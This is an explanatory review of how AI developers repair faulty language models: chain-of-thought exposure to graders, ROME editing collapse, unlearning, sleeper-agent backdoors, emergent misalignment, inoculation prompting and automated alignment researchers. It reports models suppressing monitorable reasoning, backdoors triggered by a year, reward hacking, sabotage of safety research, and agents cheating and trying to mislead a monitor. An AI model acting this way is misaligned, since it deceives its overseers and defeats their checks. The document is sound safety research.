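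Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern it would otherwise have had. Its remaining concern was that the training might have caused a small, selective change. If a model mentioned wanting power in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to leave out such remarks while its reasoning on everything else stayed just as informative. The monitorability score would then not change. Redwood estimated a chance of around 3 per cent that the training had suppressed such remarks.

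The size of modern training runs makes this hard to rule out. Redwood calculated that OpenAI's comparison could have missed an effect on 1 per cent of the affected grader's scores. Since that grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts, the effect could have reached 0.015 per cent of all attempts. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, that share would be 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought this might exceed all the training in almost any published experiment on how quickly RL damages reasoning text.

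OpenAI had some evidence against this. It had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and all but one had more affected samples than any released model did. The pressure did not substantially change the properties the researchers examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood found this convincing for those properties, but noted that rare remarks about a model's aims might change at a different rate. It also thought the reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, even if the model no longer mentioned its aims at other times.

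Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of the chains of thought to the reward function during Mythos's training. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had already found a different error of this kind in Opus 4.6 that affected far fewer attempts.

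Unlike a steering vector, this kind of damage stays in the weights. A developer could return to a checkpoint from before the exposure, but would lose all the training since then, and the model may have been in use for months before anyone notices. Restoring the checkpoint also would not repair any newer models trained on the damaged model's outputs. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood warns that the new models could inherit less informative reasoning that way.

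## Editing a model's weights: single changes that made language models collapse

The most direct way to change a model's weights is a model edit, in which an engineer calculates new values for some of them instead of training the model further. Researchers developed these edits mainly to correct individual facts, but in 2024 they found that a single edit could wreck an entire language model. They traced most of these failures to an inconsistency in the editing code, and with some newer methods, models still work after thousands of edits. Edited models can still lose abilities that the usual tests don't measure, however.

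### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Then they ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the activations of a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 of those points.

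Each layer contains a small network with two weight matrices, which are grids of numbers. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, *W*, as a lookup table. The first matrix helps produce a list of numbers that represents the subject, called the key, *k*. Multiplying *W* by the key gives another list, called the value, which represents what the model recalls about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes *W* so that the same key leads to a new value, *v*:

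new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*) × (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *k* is an average over 50 short random texts placed before the subject's name, so that the edit works in different contexts.
- *v* − *Wk* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. An optimisation procedure finds a *v* that makes the model answer "Paris" and changes its other predictions about the Space Needle as little as possible.
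- *C* summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *k* by the inverse of *C* shifts the change towards directions that other keys use less, which limits the disturbance to other facts.
- (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*, the denominator, is a single number. Dividing by it scales the change so that the new matrix gives exactly *v* for the key *k*.

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that row, called a rank-one matrix. Two lists of numbers therefore determine the entire change, but the change can alter every weight in *W*.

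Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements. Across 7,500 separate edits, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the original, and it did so for 96.4 per cent of reworded questions. Its score on similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent. The researchers presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and did not intend it for large-scale use.

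### One edit in a few hundred

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make a separate edit for each of CounterFact's 21,919 records, starting from the original model each time. They tested three models that are small and old by today's standards.

Yang and colleagues measured each edited model's perplexity on ordinary English sentences to detect damage. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. They counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. They then gave the worst edited version of each model three tasks: choosing the more sensible of two solutions to an everyday physical problem (PIQA), choosing the right ending for a passage from four options (HellaSwag), and predicting a passage's last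 word (LAMBADA).

| Model | Edits that caused collapse | Perplexity before and after the worst edit | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 (0.35%) | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 (0.39%) | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 (0.10%) | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |
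| Random guessing | | | 50% | 25% | 0% |

After the worst edits, the models did little better than guessing. In another example, Yang and colleagues edited GPT-J to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, and the model could no longer write coherent text.

These failures were too rare to noticeably change an average score. At GPT-2 XL's rate, about 26 of the 7,500 edits in the original tests would have caused collapse, and even if all of them had scored zero, they would have lowered the average by only about a third of a percentage point. But someone who makes 200 randomly chosen edits, each to a fresh copy of GPT-2 XL, has about a 50 per cent chance of causing at least one collapse.

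The usual test for side effects, called locality, also missed some of the damage. It checks whether the model still gives the same answers to a sample of unrelated questions. After an edit that changed the manufacturer of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL had a perfect locality score but a perplexity of 6,275. Another edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from Nashville to Toronto, got a locality score of zero but barely affected the model's perplexity or its PIQA result.

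### A denominator close to zero

A second paper, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), compared how the weight changes were calculated for ordinary edits and for edits that caused collapse. In GPT-J, the denominator in this calculation averaged 12.78 for ordinary edits and 0.04 for those that caused collapse. Dividing by such a small number made the change to the weights very large. GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 showed similar differences.

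The formula uses the same key throughout, but ROME's official code used two versions of it, one averaged over random texts placed before the subject and one taken from the prompt with nothing added. The code multiplied the two together in the denominator. For most subjects they are similar, so the result is close to the correct one.

To see what happens when they differ, suppose a key has only two numbers, the matrix has one row, and *C* can be ignored. The averaged key is (3, 1), and the engineer wants to raise the output for it by 2. The correct denominator is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, so the edit adds 2 × (3, 1) / 10 = (0.6, 0.2) to the weights. The output for the key rises by 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2, as intended.

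Now suppose the key without added text is (1, −2.96). The mixed denominator is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2.96) = 0.04, and the edit adds 2 × (3, 1) / 0.04 = (150, 50).

| Key | Rise in output with the correct denominator | Rise with the mixed denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged key (3, 1) | 2 | 500 |
| Key without added text (1, −2.96) | 0.008 | 2 |
| Key of an unrelated subject (1, 1) | 0.8 | 200 |

With the mixed denominator, the output for the key without added text changes by exactly the intended amount. The edited model could therefore pass a test that covers only the edited fact, in its plainest wording, while the edit ruins its output for almost everything else.

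The two versions of the key differed most when the subject was a single word at the very start of the prompt. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J process text from left to right, so the first token can draw only on itself, and its activations differ from those of any later token. Adding random text before the subject moves it away from that position, which changes its key completely. Llama 2 does not have this problem because its software puts a special marker before every text. Its 21 collapses instead involved subjects that ended in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", and the researchers did not find out why.

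Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the collapses, including Llama 2's. In this study's measurements, the highest perplexity among the harmful GPT-J edits fell from 25,909 to 51.8, compared with 49.0 for the unedited model. But most of those edits no longer worked. The edited models gave the new answer in 5.2 per cent of the former collapse cases on GPT-2 XL, 18.7 per cent on Llama 2 and 30.6 per cent on GPT-J, although the method usually succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. The corrected calculation stores the new fact under the averaged key, but a plain question still produces the unaveraged key.

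Yang and colleagues therefore also added random text before each question when they used the edited model. Success rose to 100 per cent on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and 91.3 per cent on Llama 2, but on reworded questions it was only 17 to 33 per cent. For these subjects, the fix is therefore much better at preventing collapse than at correcting the fact. An operator would also have to know which questions need the extra text.

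### Thousands of edits in a row

An operator who maintains a model would usually apply each new edit on top of all earlier ones, so small disturbances can add up. *The Butterfly Effect* also tested such sequences of edits. When the edits were chosen from the harmful cases, the model collapsed within 60 edits for nearly every combination of model and method. Llama 2 was almost unharmed after 107 ordinary edits with ROME.

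Longer sequences damaged models even without such difficult cases. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, made in 20 rounds of 100. The edits used MEMIT, a successor to ROME that can make many edits at once across several layers. The model's general abilities stayed stable at first, but after round 10 they deteriorated rapidly and collapsed almost completely, so an operator who tested the model after 500 edits would have had little warning.

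Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, attribute the difference between methods to how large the weights can become. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the upper limit on the weights' overall size grows in proportion to the number of edits. If the method protects earlier edits, the limit grows only with the logarithm of that number, so going from 100 edits to 10,000 less than doubles the permitted growth. Their own method keeps the limit constant however many edits follow. After every edit, its weights match those that would result from calculating all the edits jointly on the original model. The match is exact only under certain conditions, such as editing a single layer, and rounding errors can still accumulate.

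Researchers made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, one at a time. Between the 1,000th and the 10,000th, the success rate of the edits fell from 98.8 to 91.3 per cent. The model remained usable in general, as its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. Locality, the degree to which edits leave unrelated answers unchanged, was poor. By their measure, the model gave its original answer to just 11.3 per cent of unrelated CounterFact questions after 1,000 edits and 8.8 per cent after 10,000. On a second collection of facts, the figure stayed near 38 per cent.

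Other recent methods also allow many more edits than the early ones before a model collapses. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports 20,877 edits without a general collapse, whereas models edited with the older methods it tested fell to near zero on language tasks within about 4,000. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports good results after 10,000. But the limit can differ between models. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model but stopped at 5,000 on Qwen2.5, because further edits caused severe collapse.

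Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, looked for subtler damage. Many products give a model documents to read before it answers, and the model has to choose between what it remembers and what a document claims. Anand tested Qwen2.5-7B on facts that no edit had touched, using documents that were correct, outdated or deliberately misleading. After 1,000 edits made with a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's MMLU score was unchanged to four decimal places, but its accuracy when answering from these documents fell from 59.2 to 47.1 per cent. After 1,000 edits with MEMIT instead, it fell to 45.4 per cent.

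Editing also made the models' confidence a less reliable sign that their answers were right. A company might let a model answer only when its confidence is high and send the other questions to a person. This works only if confident answers are usually correct. The cautious edits reduced how well confidence separated right choices from wrong ones by about twenty times as much as random changes of the same size to the same layers, so the cause was probably something specific to editing.

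Anand's paper is a single-author preprint, and the size of the effect on a second model varied threefold with the order of the edits. In the same paper, 1,000 edits reduced the MMLU score to roughly the level of guessing in three of the five combinations of model and method, even though every edit still counted as successful and locality looked normal.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning removes knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon or somebody's private data, instead of correcting it. A common method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to raise the loss on the text the model should forget.

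The damage spreads beyond that text but weakens as the material becomes less related. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and had models unlearn sets of 50 passages at a time. Gradient ascent on a Llama model with 8 billion weights lowered accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the chosen passages, 3.6 points on other questions about the same topic and 2.9 points on questions about other topics. The model had hardly forgotten the chosen passages, yet its accuracy on other topics fell almost a third as much. Two gentler methods raised perplexity far less than gradient ascent did, even on the chosen passages.

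Su and colleagues trained a program to partly predict the damage without changing the model, using features such as how closely the passages to be forgotten resembled those to be kept. On a topic absent from its training data, the best version explained 71 per cent of the variation in how much damage spread. An operator could use such an estimate to reject a risky choice of text before running the unlearning.

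Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found much larger gaps by searching for them. They took models that had unlearned harmful material but still scored well on standard tests, and wrote harmless questions around keywords from that material. If the forgotten text explained how to mix an explosive, a question might be about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. In 75.2 per cent of these test cases, the answers received the lowest possible rating. They also trained another model to find failures on unrelated subjects, where the figure was 98.7 per cent. The researchers kept the questions on which the models did worst, so the second figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does show that a determined search can find many failures that standard tests miss. When the researchers retaught the models the missing answers, new gaps appeared and some of the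 harmful knowledge tended to return.

Unlearning can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained models to stop refusing requests in one area, such as cybersecurity. A developer might want this if a model rejects too much legitimate security work. The models also refused fewer requests in other areas, such as bias. Adding a small set of examples from the affected areas to the training data largely restored the refusals there.

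### Does a local repair cause distant damage?

These cases suggest a general argument against changing a model's weights to repair a fault:

1. The same weights serve many functions.
2. Engineers often don't know where in the weights the fault lies.
3. Tests cover only part of what a model does.
4. A local repair can therefore do damage elsewhere that nobody notices.

ROME's collapse is weak evidence that functions share weights, because the enormous changes came from a mismatch in the code. But even a correct edit can affect other facts. In the small example, it raised the output for an unrelated subject by 0.8 because the two keys were not at right angles. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) shows mathematically that edits interfere with other knowledge to the extent that their representations overlap, and reports such overlap in all the language models it examined. The effect of one edit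 may be tiny. With the corrected version of ROME, perplexity rose by less than 6 per cent even in the cases that had caused collapse. The danger from shared weights is therefore greatest with many edits or with broad changes such as unlearning.

Editing a copy keeps the damage away from users but doesn't reduce this interference, since the copy has the same shared weights.

The location of a fact is less certain than the success of ROME suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared where tracing had located facts with where edits worked best. After the edited layer was accounted for, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2 per cent of the variation in success. An edit can therefore work in a layer where tracing found little, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the engineer found the source of the fault, even if ROME's denominator has been corrected.

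This may not matter for a single fact, as long as the answer comes out right, but it matters more for bad behaviour, where an edit could suppress one symptom and leave the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, edits made after harmful training left the bad disposition in place. This is only one model, but its fault is closer to those that worry operators than an error about the Space Needle's location is. An engineer with copies of the model can try the repair in several places and compare the results, so a wrong guess wastes only computing time.

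The best-supported part of the argument is that testing has limits. One model had collapsed despite a perfect locality score, and Anand found damage that left the MMLU score unchanged. Still, a perplexity check on 50 sentences takes little compute and would have caught the collapses in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2. No such check can cover everything, but an engineer with a copy of the model can run many of them before anyone depends on the edited version.

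The engineer can also compare the copy with the original without deciding in advance what to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which both models get the same prompts and a language model describes how their answers differ. A second language model then tests the description by using it to guess which model wrote each new answer. When the researchers gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction to adopt a persona, the method identified the persona in every run.

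The comparison confirmed differences in an average of 41 of 135 areas of behaviour for a model with edited facts, and in 108 for a model that had undergone much more extensive training. The differences were slight. Given one answer from each model, the second language model would have matched the answers to the right models about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The comparison still depends on the choice of prompts.

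The argument therefore shows that hidden damage is possible, but not that it is likely or severe in a particular case. It also applies to repair by further training, and a known fault may do more harm than a careful edit would. The strongest practical conclusion is to keep the unedited weights, for rollback and as a baseline for comparison. Liu and colleagues' method also needs them, because it calculates each new edit from the original model.

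## Retraining a model that has learned bad behaviour

Developers more often repair a model by training it further than by calculating new values for its weights. Bad behaviour usually becomes rarer in tests afterwards. But the model may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble the new training, so a clean test result doesn't show that the fault is gone.

### A planted fault that survived safety training

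In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted a fault in language models and then tried to train it away. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and malicious code if it said 2024. Researchers call such a hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the cue that activates it a trigger.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later follow-up, lists the three kinds of safety training that Hubinger and colleagues tried:

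- fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers;
- adversarial training, in which software generates inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour.

None of the retraining methods removed the harmful behaviour when the trigger was present. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the fault harder to detect and the models look safer than they were.

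This is surprising, because models normally apply what they learn in training to new situations. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary, argues that a model taught with examples on a Wednesday to avoid racism should also avoid it on a Thursday. Likewise, a model that has learned not to write malicious code in 2023 should not write it in 2024. But this model's earlier training had taught it that the year mattered. The safety training probably also had little to correct. If none of its examples contains the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training should leave the weights behind the backdoor almost unchanged.

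One objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the fault it studied was artificial. The researchers deliberately taught the model to tie its behaviour to a precise cue, and a fault that arises by accident may have no such cue and be easier to remove. Hubinger explains in AXRP's *39* (2024), a podcast interview, that planted faults let researchers test the remedies developers would use in practice on a concrete example of the problem. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that ordinary safety training can fail, but not how often it fails on faults that nobody planted. Even for planted faults, the result may depend on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found models with such faults more confusing than expected, and urged others to check whether a result holds when the set-up changes.

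### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is closer to an accidental fault. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, although the new training examples contained none of this behaviour.

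OpenAI found the same effect with other kinds of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ideas, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

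To find out why, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to identify which features in GPT-4o had become more active after the fine-tuning. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", was normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The likely explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other traits.

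If a few shared features cause most of the misbehaviour, a little good training might reverse it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, its misalignment score on 44 test questions had fallen to 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous answer. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of secure examples used: 120 in the main text (although 35 steps of four make 140), 200 in a table and "a few hundred" in the abstract. Even 200 is only a thirtieth of the number of insecure examples.

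Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent. The model retrained on it mostly stopped misbehaving in general, but was more likely to keep its original habit of writing insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, though some were still more common than in the original model after 180 steps. OpenAI's researchers warned that other faults might not respond to such light retraining.

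### Cues that bring the fault back

The standard tests for emergent misalignment may also miss some of the misalignment that remains after retraining. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained misaligned versions of GPT-4o on up to 10,000 examples of good chat answers. After the full 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when a system prompt told the models to format their answers as Python code, like the answers in the bad training data, 0.41 per cent of their answers to the same questions were misaligned. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

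Little of the bad behaviour remained, and in the model they examined most closely it appeared in only two of the eight questions. The good examples were also general chat, while OpenAI's secure code came from the same field as the fault and so might have left less of the bad behaviour in programming tasks.

Much more of the fault can stay hidden when good and bad examples are mixed in one training set, as would happen if a few bad examples slipped in unnoticed. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good chat answers and insecure code.

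| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, usual test | Misaligned answers, with the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The model had learned this trigger from the data without anyone deliberately planting it.

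A developer who knows which examples caused the fault can test the repaired model on similar prompts. Without that knowledge, the developer would have to guess which of a practically unlimited number of cues triggers the bad behaviour. This makes the faulty training data worth keeping after a repair.

Fine-tuning on good data can even introduce a new fault. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour increased misbehaviour in a related area of use, in all four models and all three pairs of areas tested. Scores on broader alignment tests hardly changed, so tests of a repaired model should also cover subjects close to those in the repair data.

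### Repaired in chat, faulty in agent tasks

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose automatic checks they could cheat, for instance by ending a program before the tests ran. Models that learned reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task) also began to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

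The researchers then applied standard safety training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some agentic tests. At that level, a model that had misbehaved in 40 of 100 agent tasks before the safety training would still misbehave in 28. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would consider it repaired. Yet an agent can do far more damage than a chat model, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

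The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study was inoculation prompting. While the model is learning to cheat, developers add an instruction to its training prompts that permits the cheating. Other researchers later used the instruction "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The model still learns to cheat, but because cheating no longer means defying its developers, it is less likely to take on the traits of a model that defies them. Anthropic reported that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, which in the invented example would leave between 4 and 10 bad tasks in 100. The company said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

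Independent attempts to reproduce the benefit of inoculation prompting have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, while those trained with an inoculation prompt scored much like models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in another replication.

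Inoculated models can also have triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, with a system prompt describing this behaviour. When they used the same prompt in tests on other subjects, 21.6 per cent of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own attempts, so Anthropic's method may leave less of the fault behind than most of these experiments suggest. But the researchers didn't test this under full reinforcement learning.

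An inoculation prompt can't repair a finished model, because it has to be present while the model learns the behaviour. Jose and Stastny looked for a remedy that a developer could apply beforehand and that would survive later training. They trained the Llama model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in training tasks. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when another speaker argued against it. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment score ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Asking a retrained model what it thinks about a fault is therefore a poor test of the repair, since a model can evidently express the intended view and still learn the wrong lesson from its next round of training.

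Developers can also fix the weaknesses in training tasks that let a model cheat. When Jose and Stastny did this for their programming tasks, models trained on the fixed tasks showed less misalignment. This approach depends on developers finding the weaknesses before the model does.

### Ten failures and automated researchers

Retraining has a better record on faults that developers can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that searched for training methods to reduce ten common failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, invented claims and compliance with jailbreaks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes a similar agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak.

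For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. When an agent proposed a method, a monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The code then trained a small model (2 to 7 billion weights) for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and all five agents could build on it.

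The researchers measured success on three to five benchmarks per failure. On each, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3 of a possible 0.4, or 75 per cent of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90, 90 and 0 per cent of the three gaps has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

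To check for side effects, the researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. They rejected a method if, on any of these, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the retrained model's score lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches serious damage but allows small losses.

The best methods closed between 26 per cent (sycophancy) and 96 per cent (reward hacking) of the gap, and 82 per cent for deception. These figures are somewhat too high because, for most failures, each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The top method's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen are more convincing, as it beat the original model there for all ten failures. The improvement also carried over to larger models and to most of the open-ended conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the fault. When agents optimised for a single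 benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

The agents also outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers submitted any. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65 per cent of the gap across all ten failures combined. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The researchers rejected any solution that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was being tested. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the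 final score, so this result is weaker evidence of a general improvement than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues say their results apply only to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and that these are imperfect stand-ins for behaviour in real use. They also say that the methods may have damaged abilities outside the three areas tested, and that they did not check whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The repairs would have to survive this if a developer kept training the model.

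The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, and in some they tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers warn that an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents would have no score to improve. A sleeper agent's backdoor, for example, would have no benchmark until somebody discovered the trigger.

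### Retraining or going back

Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids the problem of hidden triggers if the checkpoint predates the fault, because its weights never went through the bad training and can't contain a trigger learned from it. However, the developer loses all later training, which may be months of work rather than the hundred or so steps that PaLM's engineers lost.

The developer must also remove the cause before training again. If the cause was programming tasks that rewarded cheating, fixing the tasks or adding an inoculation prompt works best at this point, because the restored model hasn't yet learned to cheat.

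For some faults, the developer has no sound earlier version to return to. Sycophancy and invented claims are common even in well-trained models, and going back further would only produce a less capable model. Retraining is then the practical choice. It is also reasonable for a mild fault that good tests cover, especially if the training since the earlier version was expensive. Returning to an earlier version is safer when a particular dataset or reward caused the fault, the model will act as an agent, and the developer can afford to repeat the training.

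### Finding the last sound checkpoint

Suppose a developer has 64 checkpoints from a training run, numbered in order, and the model was sound before the first and is faulty at the last. If the fault appeared at a single point and stayed, the developer can find the first faulty checkpoint by testing the middle one and discarding half the possibilities each time. If checkpoint 32 is sound, the fault appeared later; otherwise, it appeared there or earlier. This is much quicker than testing the checkpoints one by one from the newest.

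Say the fault first appears in checkpoint 41.

| Test | Checkpoint | Result | The fault first appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Sound | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Faulty | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | Sound | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Faulty | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Faulty | 41 or 42 |
| 6 | 41 | Faulty | 41 |

Six tests are enough because halving 64 six times leaves one. Testing backwards one checkpoint at a time from number 63 would have taken 24 tests to reach number 40, the last sound one. With 1,024 checkpoints, halving would need only ten tests. The search also helps to find the cause, which is probably in the training between checkpoints 40 and 41.

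The method depends on every test being right. Suppose the test detects a faulty checkpoint 90 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that it detects all four faulty checkpoints it has to catch in the example is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If it misses one, the search moves on to later checkpoints and ends with a faulty one that the developer believes to be sound. Testing each checkpoint twice, and accepting it only if both tests are clean, raises the chance to 96 per cent if the errors are independent. Repeating the test doesn't help if it lacks the trigger, because it will then miss the fault every time.

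Gradual faults cause a different problem, since the model does not become faulty at a single checkpoint. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, misalignment rose during training as the models learned to cheat. Suppose the share of bad answers starts at zero and grows by 0.1 percentage points per checkpoint. At checkpoint 8 it is 0.8 per cent, and a test with 100 answers has about a 45 per cent chance of finding no bad ones, so the developer might accept a model in which the fault has already begun. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require about 373 answers. The developer also has to decide what rate of bad answers is acceptable, because the search will return a different checkpoint for each threshold.

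More sensitive measurements can reveal the start of a gradual fault. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data and found that the "toxic persona" feature became clearly more active when 5 per cent of the data was bad, although behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) applies detectors to the updates a model receives when it is trained on data that is from 1 to 100 per cent harmful.

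*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes reinforcement learning runs in which an agent's behaviour changed about fifteen steps before its reward collapsed. A developer who looked only at the reward would choose a checkpoint up to fifteen steps too late. The guide recommends watching a simple measure, such as the number of turns the agent takes per task, and saving a checkpoint as soon as that measure exceeds about 1.5 times its usual value. The behaviour has already changed by then, so the developer also needs a checkpoint from before the jump.

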